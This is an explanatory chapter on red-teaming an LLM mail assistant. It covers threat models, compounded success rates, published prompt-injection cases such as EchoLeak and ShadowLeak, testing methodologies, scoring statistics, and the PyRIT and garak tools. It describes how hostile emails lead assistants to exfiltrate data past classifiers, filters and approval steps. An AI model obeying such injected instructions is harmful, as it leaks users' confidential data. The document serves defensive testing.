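A report that only goes through OWASP's headings usually has ten findings sections in the same order, including some that don't apply to the product. The parts company has never trained a model, so a page stating that its training data is free of poisoning is filler. The severity ratings may follow OWASP's ranking, with prompt injection rated critical even if the assistant can't disclose anything. The text may also be so general that it would still be accurate with another company's name on the cover. A real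 finding about the mail assistant would mention the invoices, the search tool and the address that received the message.

A report in which every finding fits under exactly one heading is also suspicious. Shifat and colleagues found that 37% of the advisories they labelled involved more than one risk, and the fraudster's main plan combines prompt injection, excessive agency and disclosure. Testing the ten risks separately would miss that combination, as would ticking off ATLAS techniques one at a time. If no finding falls outside the headings, the testers may not have tried parts of the system that the list doesn't cover, such as the login page.

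Some good teams arrange their findings under OWASP's headings because the client's auditor wants them that way. The client can ask for the order in which the testers worked and for a full transcript of one attempt, successful or not. A team that followed a threat model will have both in its notes.

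## Testing the whole system, stage by stage

The parts company's testers now have a fraudster to imitate and a plan of attack. The fraudster can't send messages directly to the language model. They have to pass through the mail server and the search tool first, and the stolen invoice then has to get out. The testers could start by pasting hostile messages into the model and counting how often it follows them, which is quick and inexpensive, but that would measure only one part of the risk.

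### One model in two systems

Consider the slower of the fraudster's routes, in which a hostile mail sits in the inbox until the assistant searches old mail for background to a clerk's request. All the rates are invented. The search retrieves the hostile mail in 50% of cases. Once the model has read it, the model obeys in 20% of cases, which here means that it finds an unpaid invoice and tries to send the details to the fraudster. If sending needs no approval, the attack succeeds in 10% of cases:

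0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10

Now suppose that a clerk has to approve every outgoing message and stops 95% of the fraudulent ones. The other 5% go out, and the attack succeeds in 0.5% of cases:

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.005

A model-level test gives a result of 20% both times, because the tester hands the mail straight to the model and stops watching once the model tries to send something. Yet one system is 20 times as exposed as the other. A manager who saw only the 20% might spend months looking for a better model. To match the effect of the approval step, that model could obey no more than 1% of hostile mails.

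Multiplying the rates is valid only if testers measure each one on the cases that got through the previous stage. The 20% has to come from emails that the search retrieved, in the form and position in which the model receives them. Position can matter a great deal. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), a test of 20 scenarios, the odds of a successful injection fell to roughly a third with each extra turn before the agent was due to reach the hostile text. At that rate, one more turn would reduce 20% to about 8%. Part of the fall probably came from agents that finished their work before they reached the text, so the figure combines agents that never read the injection with agents that read it but didn't follow it.

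The clerk's 95% needs the same care, since a mail that is good at misleading the model may also produce a message that is good at misleading the clerk. Suppose half of the fraudster's mails are clumsy and half are well disguised. The model obeys 5% of the clumsy ones and 35% of the disguised ones, which still averages 20%. The clerk lets through 1% of the messages that result from clumsy mails and 9% of those that result from disguised ones, an average of 5%. The attack then succeeds in 0.8% of cases instead of 0.5%:

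0.50 × (0.50 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.09) = 0.008

The error comes from testing the clerk on an equal mix of the two kinds, although most messages that reach the clerk come from disguised mails. The clerk would let through 8% of the messages that the misled assistant writes, and multiplying with that rate would give the right answer again. A fraudster who learned to send only disguised mails would succeed in about 1.6% of cases.

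The result also covers only one message on one route, but a fraudster can send many messages and use other routes. The image link in a clerk's summary would leak an invoice number without any outgoing mail for the clerk to approve, and a fraudster with a stolen password would bypass the assistant.

### Attacks through the surrounding software

Microsoft's AI Red Team has described two operations in which the software around the model was essential to the attack. One target was the video-processing service mentioned earlier. It used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video, that allowed server-side request forgery. Without having to mislead a model, an attacker could upload a specially made video file, make the service send requests to internal resources, and possibly gain higher privileges. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from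 the network.

In the other operation, the testers had to work through the model, using prompts they wrote by hand. For reconnaissance, they prompted it in a language with little training text to find out which internal Python functions the system had. They then used indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. When the system ran the script, it sent out private user data.

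Testing the model alone could have shown that it would reveal function names or write a suspicious script, but not that the system would run the script with access to users' data, which made the theft possible. Microsoft named neither product and published no success rates, so the two cases are good evidence that such attacks work but don't show how common the flaws are.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read an employee's mail and documents, is a closer counterpart to the mail assistant. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack on Copilot that began with a crafted email from an outsider. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the answer contained an image address with internal data encoded in it, and the employee's browser sent the data out by requesting the image. The attack got past Copilot's injection classifier, a filter that removed external links, and browser rules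 against loading content from unapproved sites.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known attacks on customers. It adds that every component in such an attack can look legitimate on its own. An assistant is supposed to receive mail and retrieve documents its user is allowed to read, so a tester who inspected the parts separately could approve them all.

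These cases fit an argument that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made in 2022 in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They wrote that academic research on attacking machine learning concentrated on sophisticated attacks, many of them gradient-based, while real attackers tended to get what they wanted by much simpler means. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the work for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

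That is a narrow claim, and a victim may be unable to tell how an attacker produced an input. The argument also depends on how much effort an attack takes. Attackers in 2022 avoided complicated methods partly because they took skill and time, and coding agents now provide some of both. The lasting part of the advice is to start with whatever is easiest for the attacker, and to keep checking what that is.

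### From the model outwards

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four areas, each with its own checklist:

| Area | What the testers examine | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's own behaviour, such as bias, jailbreaks and leaks of training data, and the security of its development | How often it obeys a hostile mail placed directly in its input |
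| Implementation | Safeguards around the model, and the store of documents it searches | Whether the filter stops the hostile mail, and whether the search retrieves it |
| System | Ordinary software, outside components, and what other software does with the model's output | The login page, the servers, the sending tool's permissions and the image links in summaries |
| Runtime | People, business processes and interactions between agents | Whether a busy clerk approves a fraudulent message |

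The four areas overlap. Access control appears in the checklists for both implementation and system, and prompt injection can cross all four. The division helps a manager see which skills a team lacks, but a system could pass a separate test in each area and still be vulnerable to an attack that spans them.

OWASP recommends starting with the model because testers can use automated tools to find many problems there early, then reuse the successful attacks on the rest of the system. It also warns against relying too heavily on these tools, because a model that passes most of the automated tests may fail others, and a model may fail because the tests were designed for a different kind of model.

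Some parts of the system are easier to test without the model. OWASP's example is a content filter, which testers can check with text they write themselves. The parts company could test its approval step the same way. Only 10% of hostile mails lead to an attempted send, so testers working through the assistant would need about 2,000 mails to show the clerks 200 fraudulent messages. They could write the 200 themselves in a day or two, but the messages would have to resemble what a misled assistant would produce.

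The checklists are too long to follow in full, and some items don't apply to a given attacker. One item is to probe patterns of power consumption. The parts company can skip it because the fraudster has an email account and no access to the provider's hardware. OWASP describes the guide as a primer that lists techniques without fully developed methods.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from the British AISI, has a more detailed sequence. It published its method in September 2024, tried it on a system that answers questions from stored documents, and revised it using the results. The revision, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), has 15 steps. In the eighth, testers move from individual prompts to the entire system.

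The testers first try a wide range of known prompt attacks on the system, without following a particular attack plan. AISI Japan considers this efficient because a prompt that gets a model to ignore its operator's instructions may be useful in several plans. Automated tools can do most of this, but the institute cautions that they report many failed attacks as successful, so an expert has to check the reported successes by hand.

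Next, the testers tailor the attacks to the product. They decide what model output would harm the software that receives it, then work backwards to an input that might produce that output. For the mail assistant, the output is a command to the sending tool that contains the fraudster's address and an invoice. Finally, they run the complete procedure, adjusting the inputs based on how the system responds, and check whether the harmful output does any damage.

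AISI Japan suggests examining whether each attack plan can get malicious input past the checks before the model, make the model produce harmful output, and get that output past the checks after the model. These three steps correspond closely to the rates in the mail example, so a team that recorded a separate rate for each could multiply them in the same way.

OWASP's areas are parts of the product, while the Japanese sequence sets out the order of the testers' work. Both start with prompts, so a team that runs late will drop whatever comes last. AISI Japan acknowledges that attack tools alone can evaluate only the risk from prompts. If the parts company's testers have eight days for the assistant, they might spend two on individual prompts and reserve six for complete attacks.

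### The eight phases of an engagement

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides a whole engagement into eight phases. When the draft opened for public comment in July, NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described what testers do in each phase. NeuralTrust has an interest in the manual's success, and the appendix features one of the company's jailbreak techniques, but the phases follow the familiar order of a security test.

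Planning comes first and sets the scope, the team and the rules of engagement. Teams easily forget to decide how far to go in confirming a flaw. AISI Japan distinguishes between showing that an attack is possible, giving evidence that it is likely to work, and carrying it out. With the outdated FFmpeg, comparing version numbers would have been enough to show a possible flaw, without the risk of sending forged requests into a live network. If the testers and the client don't agree on this in advance, the client may receive only a list of theoretical weaknesses when it expected proof, or the testers may crash a server to prove a flaw that the client only wanted listed.

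In the reconnaissance phase, the testers gather information about the system. They may infer the model family behind a product from the way it refuses unsafe requests. The parts company's testers would use the assistant's replies to ordinary enquiries to write a short description of its likely model, behaviour and defences. This phase goes wrong when the client hands over the design documents to save time and everyone forgets that the fraudster wouldn't have them. OWASP's 2025 guide does recommend giving testers some inside knowledge of systems that are deeply integrated into a business. The parts company could share this knowledge after the first day, as long as the notes show what the testers discovered without it.

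The testers then map the attack surface, which is every point where someone can reach or influence the system. They mark where data flows, where trusted and untrusted material meet, and which safeguards are supposed to protect each point. They turn the map into a test plan by adding techniques from ATLAS or OWASP's lists. A map drawn from the design documents may omit things the developers didn't intend, such as an old mailbox copy on a forgotten server. It may also omit systems outside the company, such as the AI provider's servers. In an attack called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email instructed ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to collect data from a user's inbox and include it in a request to the attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that the request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own computers might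 show no sign of it.

In the exploitation phase, the testers carry out the attacks. For the mail assistant, they would send the hostile mails, make the clerks' ordinary requests, and follow each mail through the search log, the model's tool calls and the test mail server. A good record shows where every attempt stopped. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) illustrates the value of such a record with 14,560 runs of indirect injections against an agent program. By one of its two scoring methods, 5.6% of the runs succeeded fully, 2.0% succeeded partly, and 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. In another 21.6%, the hostile content reached the model but the attack did not succeed even partly.

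A report that gave only the 5.6% would leave out that last group. In those runs, nothing outside the model blocked the hostile text, and the model didn't clearly refuse, so a different model or a better-worded attack might have produced another result. Testers in this phase commonly make the mistake of stopping at the first obedient reply. They save a screenshot of the assistant agreeing to send an invoice and never check whether the mail server received one.

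The next phase, persistence and escalation, covers what an attacker can do after the first success. The testers check whether the compromise outlasts the session, for example in an agent's memory or tools, and whether the attacker can move on to actions that should be off limits. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) examined twelve incidents from 2024 and found persistence in five and movement to other systems or users in three. At the parts company, the assistant has no memory, but the inbox can serve as one. If the assistant quoted a hostile email's instructions in a reply to a colleague, the sent folder would hold a second copy.

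Testers normally restore the system to a clean state after every attempt so that one attempt doesn't affect the next. This also deletes whatever the attacker left behind, so testers can miss persistence. The parts company should leave one copy of the system running for several days after a successful injection, while clerks make ordinary requests.

The testers then assess the impact: which data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread, and how severe it is. One invoice in an outgoing message meets the threat model's definition of harm, but the managers will want to know whether the same attack could have taken all 300. Severity scores depend on who assigns them. Using the same scoring system, Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high).

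An attack's impact also depends on how quickly somebody notices it. AISI Japan wants testers to report whether the operator detected each successful attack. But it also advises them to ask for suppressed alerts or relaxed monitoring where the test would flood defenders with warnings. A company that does this can't learn whether its staff would have caught the fraudster. It would be better to leave the alerts on for at least the complete attacks, with one person who knows about the test ready to prevent an unnecessary emergency response.

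The second-to-last phase, evaluation and reporting, produces success rates and evidence that another team can reproduce. It fails when it gives only one overall rate, which hides the results of each stage. In the last phase, remediation, the company fixes the flaws, and the testers provide a way to detect each confirmed attack and turn the attack into a test that engineers can rerun. None of the testers' temporary accounts or relaxed settings can remain, or the test will have weakened the system. A typical failure in this phase is to block the exact wording of the testers' email but still let the assistant write to any address.

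The order is a guide, since testers will return to earlier stages as they make discoveries. If an exploit shows that the assistant can also open attachments, they need to add the new route to the map and decide whether to spend some of the remaining days testing it.

### When to test the model alone

Sinha and colleagues argue that red teams must test AI "as *systems*, not as AI models". They are right about the parts company, but some developers have no finished system to test or can't rely on the one they have.

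When a developer openly releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to refuse less. The developer should therefore test the model without its outer safeguards and assume that attackers will modify it. Good results from testing the developer's own chatbot, with all its filters on, would be poor evidence that the released model is safe.

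Dangerous knowledge is another case. If a model can give useful help with a biological weapon, the harm begins when someone reads the answer, even if the system has no sending tool or database. The developer needs to know what the model can explain when its safeguards fail, because that determines how strong the safeguards must be. The developer still needs a system-level test to find out whether they hold.

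Developers can't anticipate every product that customers will build with their models, but they can test the models in realistic settings. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 records of real agents doing coding and personal tasks. In each record, it chose a point where an outsider could plausibly have inserted text, gave an automated attacker a goal that the agent could achieve in a single turn, and replayed the session from that point with the model under test.

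Replaying a session is much closer to practice than using a bare prompt, but it measures the same stage as the 20% in the mail example. The replay starts when the hostile text arrives, so it doesn't account for the chance that a search would never have retrieved that text. Because the attacker's goal takes one turn, the test also leaves out longer attacks. According to the report, a replayed session can make a different model behave unexpectedly, and the attacker had trained against Claude models, so comparisons between models are uncertain. A company choosing a model could use such results to narrow its options, then test the product it builds.

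### What each kind of test misses

| | Model-level test | System-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Best used for | Comparing models, finding dangerous knowledge, and checking a new version quickly | Finding out whether a particular attacker could cause a particular harm |
| Misses | Permissions, ordinary software flaws, routes around the model, and the effect of controls outside it | Weaknesses that other controls happen to conceal, and behaviour in products with a different design |
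| Typical wrong conclusion | "The model resists injection, so the assistant is safe" | "The attack failed, so the model resists injection" |

A system-level test can miss a model's weakness when other controls are good. Suppose the testers send 100 hostile mails to the version of the assistant that needs approval. On average 0.5 attacks will succeed, so the testers will probably record no successes. The managers might then remove approval as a nuisance. The model would still obey 20% of the hostile mails it read, and the success rate would rise to 10%. The testers could have warned the managers adequately by also reporting that about ten fraudulent messages had reached the clerks.

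System-level tests also cost more per attempt, which limits how many variations a team can try. Their results apply only to the configuration tested. If the company changes the search tool so that it retrieves twice as much old mail, the 50% figure is out of date even though the model is the same.

Neither kind of test covers harms outside its threat model. In a similar example from CSET, a tool that uses injected prompts to make a company's assistant leak confidential information by email does not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own. In the second case the users are harmless, so there is no hostile email to send. To test for that risk, the parts company would have to give the assistant ordinary work, perhaps for weeks, and watch what it does with its tools.

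## Repeating attacks and scoring the results

A language model's replies usually vary at random, so it can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next without being changed. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to take over "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to conquer. If the institute had run the test only once, it would probably have seen a failure and might have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

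Although one success proves that an attack is possible, testers learn very little from one failure. If the mail assistant's model follows the instructions in 20% of the hostile emails it reads, a tester who tries only one has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach a stated goal under stated conditions. If 18 of 300 hostile emails get an invoice out of the mail assistant, the rate is 6%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing this rate between products or from year to year often doesn't support the conclusions people draw.

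The researchers, who work at Microsoft, treat a measured attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. Two rates are comparable only if testers use the same goal, attacker access, number of tries and judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Otherwise, the comparison is like one between two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another.

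Goals vary in difficulty, and some aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study of 17 jailbreak methods that used 160 supposedly harmful requests. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded with no jailbreak. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model could therefore get a bad score by answering reasonable questions.

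Access matters because some researchers develop an attack directly on the model they are testing, while others develop it on a different model and check whether it also works on the target. In the mail example, a tester who has read the assistant's hidden instructions can write an email to fit them, which the fraudster can't do.

The number of tries can change a rate more than the attack itself does. One research team reported an 89% success rate for its jailbreak on a version of the model Llama 2, compared with 31% for an older method. The new method varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, and the team collected 392 replies to each request, then judged the most promising one. It collected only one reply per request for the older method. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per try will almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 tries:

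1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that just repeating a request can work as well as most of the jailbreaks.

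### Errors by the judge

Testers often use a language model as the judge because people can't read thousands of replies. The judge will miss some successes and report some false ones, so the measured rate depends on both kinds of error:

measured rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. It would produce the 60% by catching 90% of successes with a 30% false alarm rate, and the 46% by catching 76% with a 16% false alarm rate. So reporting the judge's overall accuracy, or using the same judge for both systems, isn't enough to make the measured rates comparable.

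They also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. Under a judge that followed fixed rules, a jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

False alarms distort results most when real successes are rare. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes but also flags 5% of failures. The measured success rate is then about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the reported successes are false. Repeated tries make the problem worse. If a judge has a 1% false alarm rate and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of marking at least one of 392 harmless replies to the same request as a success.

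The parts company can avoid most of this because its test mail server either records an invoice in an outgoing message or doesn't. The company might report, "Outside testers, who had not seen the assistant's instructions, sent 300 different emails once each, and 18 caused an invoice to reach the test server." Another team could repeat this test and compare rates.

### Three hundred failures in a row

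Now suppose that all 300 emails fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each email had the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)^300. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore report a success rate of 1% per trial as the 95% upper confidence bound. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound when none succeed.

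A 1% risk sounds small, but email is cheap and the fraudster can keep trying. With 100 independent tries at 1% each, the chance of at least one success is 63%:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The same calculation gives these results for other rates:

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

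The true rate may be far below the bound, so the 63% is a worst case that the test hasn't ruled out, rather than a forecast. The testers would need about 5,840 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that 100 independent tries have less than a 5% chance of producing at least one success.

These calculations depend on the tries being independent, and that independence is easy to lose. If the testers send one email 300 times, they learn only about that email. A 20% average could mean that every email works a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of the emails always work and the rest never do. Ten tries with one randomly chosen email would succeed at least once 89% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they made replies more random. The average success rate of single tries stayed mostly unchanged, at around 20%,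 but more requests had a small chance of success, so repeated tries worked much better.

NIST's AI 800-3 makes a related distinction between uncertainty about a model's score on a fixed set of questions and the larger uncertainty about how it would do on the wider range of questions the set represents. For the parts company, the wider range is every email a fraudster might write, so sending 300 varied emails once each would usually be more informative than sending 50 six times each.

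One attempt can also affect the next. RAND's 2026 study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that an AI model exploited progress a different model had already made on the target system. Unless testers reset the system between runs, they can't treat the runs as independent.

Defenders can also respond between attempts. If clerks have to approve outgoing messages, a clerk who has just stopped a fraudulent one will probably check the next one more carefully, and the company may block the sender. The 63% would then be too high, but only if the staff notice a pattern and act on it.

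Testers also have to decide when to stop. The AI Security Institute has released optstop, a free tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. A team without such a tool should set the number of trials in advance, because stopping when the results look good will make the measured attack success rate too low.

### Attackers who learn from failure

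The 1% bound assumes that the fraudster's emails resemble the ones in the test. But the fraudster can read the assistant's reply, work out why the last email failed and write a better one. Sending the original 300 emails another 300 times would reduce the statistical uncertainty without showing whether the better email would work.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original tests had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but had typically used a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. When Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and kept improving them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

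Their result doesn't mean that a fraudster would beat the mail assistant 90% of the time. They tested whether the defences could be beaten and did not try to measure how difficult it was. They assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and tested each defence by itself, whereas the fraudster has $2,000 and has to get past a mail filter and possibly a clerk as well as the model.

A better measure for an adaptive attack is how many days, dollars and attempts the testers used before their first success. If they never succeeded, they should report how much of each they used and how they changed their approach. The company can report this result alongside the rate for the fixed set of emails, which is still useful for comparing two versions of the assistant.

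### How PyRIT and garak work

Few teams can send and score hundreds of attacks by hand. Two free tools automate much of the work: PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which Microsoft's AI Red Team developed alongside its own operations, and garak, which NVIDIA maintains. Their parts have different names but do similar jobs:

| Job | PyRIT | garak |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the attacks | Datasets of prompts and jailbreak templates | Probes, each designed to cause a particular failure |
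| Change the wording or format | Converters | Buffs |
| Connect to the system under test | Targets | Generators |
| Organise the run | Attacks, which may last one message or many | Harnesses |
| Judge the replies | Scorers | Detectors |
| Keep the evidence | A database of conversations and scores | A full report and a separate log of successes |

A PyRIT user begins with an objective, such as getting an assistant to disclose an invoice. In an attack with several messages, PyRIT sends a prompt to the target and a scorer checks whether the reply meets the objective. If it doesn't, PyRIT can use the reply and the score to produce the next prompt. Converters can rephrase the prompt, translate it or put it in a Word document, and the user can combine several of them. According to Microsoft's documentation, the target can also be something other than a model, such as a storage account. For indirect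 prompt injection, PyRIT can put hostile text there that the model will read later.

PyRIT can test more than a chat window, and Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists web applications among its targets. But it concentrates on the language model's part in the system, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. It doesn't replace a scan for outdated software or a test of the staff login page. The user has to choose the attacker and the objective, and to check whether an invoice was emailed outside the company, the user has to connect a scorer to the mail server's records.

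A garak run is closer to a vulnerability scan. By default, garak runs every active probe it has for the target. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes for failures ranging from leaked data to invented software packages. Garak collects five replies to each prompt by default and passes them to detectors, which often use a classifier or look for keywords. The user gets a pass rate for each combination of probe and detector.

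At five replies per prompt, a result of 840 passes out of 840 covers only 168 prompts. Replies to the same prompt are likely to resemble each other, so the shortcut of dividing 3 by 840 would make the bound too low. garak also calculates confidence intervals, by default with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results. The basic bootstrap fails after a perfect run, because every resample is also perfect and the interval has zero width.

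In garak's list of common questions, the developers answer "No" to whether its results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but users can't meaningfully compare scores from different probes. To help users interpret the scores, garak compares a model's pass rates with those of a selection of other recent models, as its *Calibration* guide explains. A buyer can use this comparison to see whether a model is better or worse than its competitors, but not whether any of them is safe enough to read a company's mail.

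Like PyRIT, garak can now test whole applications as well as models alone, and some of its probes adapt to the target. The parts company could write a small program that delivers each prompt as an email and returns the assistant's reply. But a detector that checks only the reply would miss an invoice sent to a different address. The run also wouldn't test the clerk who approves messages, look for flaws in the mail server, or show whether anyone noticed the 190 kinds of attack in the inbox.

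### Red teaming and safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs used to score and compare models. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish benchmarking from red teaming, and separate teams at Microsoft do each. A benchmark makes it easy to compare many models, but it can only measure harms that someone has already defined. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm or harms that arise only in one product.

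For example, Microsoft's testers wanted to know whether a new model could persuade people to take foolish risks. They jailbroke it, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated telephone scammer. A benchmark of written questions would not have led them to build it. But once testers have found such a danger, other people can write a benchmark for it and check every later model with little effort.

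The tools blur this distinction. A team that uses PyRIT to send the same 500 prompts to every product is running a benchmark. A garak scan with fixed prompts is similar, although *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a Red Hat tutorial, presents one as a "red teaming scan". In practice, when an attack fails, a red team tries to work out what stopped it and how to get around it, whereas a team running a benchmark goes on to the next prompt.

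That freedom makes red team results hard to compare. Two teams that pursue the same goal may try different methods, and a more skilled team will make the same product look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues object when people turn a collection of examples into a percentage and use it to rank products. They accept the testing itself, because an example of a serious failure is valuable even if nobody knows how often it happens.

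A developer may train a model on the questions in a fixed test, deliberately or by accident. The score then improves even if the model is no safer. A company that buys a model because of its benchmark score should ask whether the questions were public before the developer trained it.

### Attacks without a human operator

Microsoft uses automation heavily but doesn't want it to replace people. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that people are needed to prioritise risks, design attacks on whole systems and define new categories of harm. They added that models are unreliable judges in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, that harm depends on culture, and that testers need emotional intelligence to see how a distressed user might take a reply.

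The reason about designing attacks has aged fastest. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Its builders had followed many recommended security practices and had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

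| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which is much of what Microsoft meant by designing an attack on a system. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier simulated networks.

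Twelve successes in twelve runs put the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at about 78%, by the same reasoning as for the 300 emails. But this rate applies only to repeated attacks on one network under test conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A criminal using the public version to attack a defended company would face safeguards and defenders that were absent from the test. RAND recommends adding active defenders to such evaluations, partly because models may soon beat every passive target.

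Results on real software are also strong, though less uniform. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes a test of the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% in the three lower categories. In a separate set of 22 smaller tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once, a figure that depends on how many tries it had.

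Together, these results are strong evidence that a red team doesn't need people to carry out every step of a long attack on ordinary software. They provide less evidence about deceiving a mail assistant or a clerk, because the institute's target was a company network and Irregular's targets were software and hardware.

### Choosing which harms matter

In a simulated network, a program can check whether the attacker has reached the target. But the AI Security Institute decided what the models should attack and what would count as success, so its tests don't evaluate Microsoft's claim that people should decide which risks come first.

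Given a description of the mail assistant, a model could help with that decision by listing dozens of possible harms, probably including some that the managers had missed. But somebody still has to decide whether a leaked invoice is worse than a wrong delivery date that stops a customer's production line. That depends on what the company owes its customers and how much loss it will accept. The managers are accountable for this judgement, and even a model that made it well would not have the authority to accept the risk on the company's behalf.

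Testers can check Microsoft's doubts about automated judges. For example, they can ask medical specialists and a model to grade the same 200 replies, then count the harmful replies the model missed and the harmless ones it flagged. If the model does well, the specialists can concentrate on disputed cases. Testers need to repeat the check for each subject and language. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals learned from English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not assume that this would hold for languages with less training data.

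There may be no agreed answer to score a model against when judging whether a reply would comfort or hurt a grieving person. Specialists and people with relevant experience can disagree, and their disagreement is useful to the company.

The parts company could divide its test accordingly. Agents would attack the login page and servers, and write and send variations of the hostile email, all inside the closed copy of the system. The managers would choose the harms, and the testers would set the limits, check every reported success and read a sample of the failures. At $168 a run, the fraudster's $2,000 would pay for 11 attempts like those on Zero Energy. The company should therefore also reconsider whether "one moderately skilled person" still describes what its attacker can do. The answer depends partly on how well the safeguards on public models prevent misuse and how soon criminals can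 get a similar model without them.

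## Reporting flaws and checking the repairs

The engineers who repair the mail assistant may not have watched the test, so they depend on the testers' report. For each finding, the report should include the threat model, the steps to reproduce the attack, the success rate and number of trials, the impact, and the affected components.

A flaw report needs to identify the affected component more precisely than by the model's name. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts in *FLARE-AI*. Developers told them that one model may have several versions and modes, and may reach users through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers need all these details to repair a flaw, but most reporting forms include only a field for the model's name or leave the other details to a free text box. Recipients also want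 to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, but only two of the forms include that question.

A finding for the mail assistant might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out the details of unpaid invoices |
| Threat model | The agreed fraudster, with no account, three weeks and $2,000 |
| Affected components | Assistant version 2.3 and the provider's model (exact version attached); the invoice search; the sending tool, which accepts any address |
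| Steps to reproduce | Restore the test copy to a clean state. Send email 114 from the evidence file to the published address. Check the log for an invoice search that no clerk requested, and the test mail server for an outgoing invoice number, amount and due date |
| Success rate | 300 different emails, sent once each: the filter stopped 210, the assistant read 90, and 18 obtained an invoice (6%). Email 114, sent 20 more times: 14 successes (70%) |
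| Impact | One email obtained the details of all 300 invented invoices |
| Detection | The log recorded the search and the outgoing message, but no alert went off |
| Suggested repair | Let the sending tool release invoice details only to the customer's address on file |
| Disclosure | Unpublished. The company has told the model's provider |

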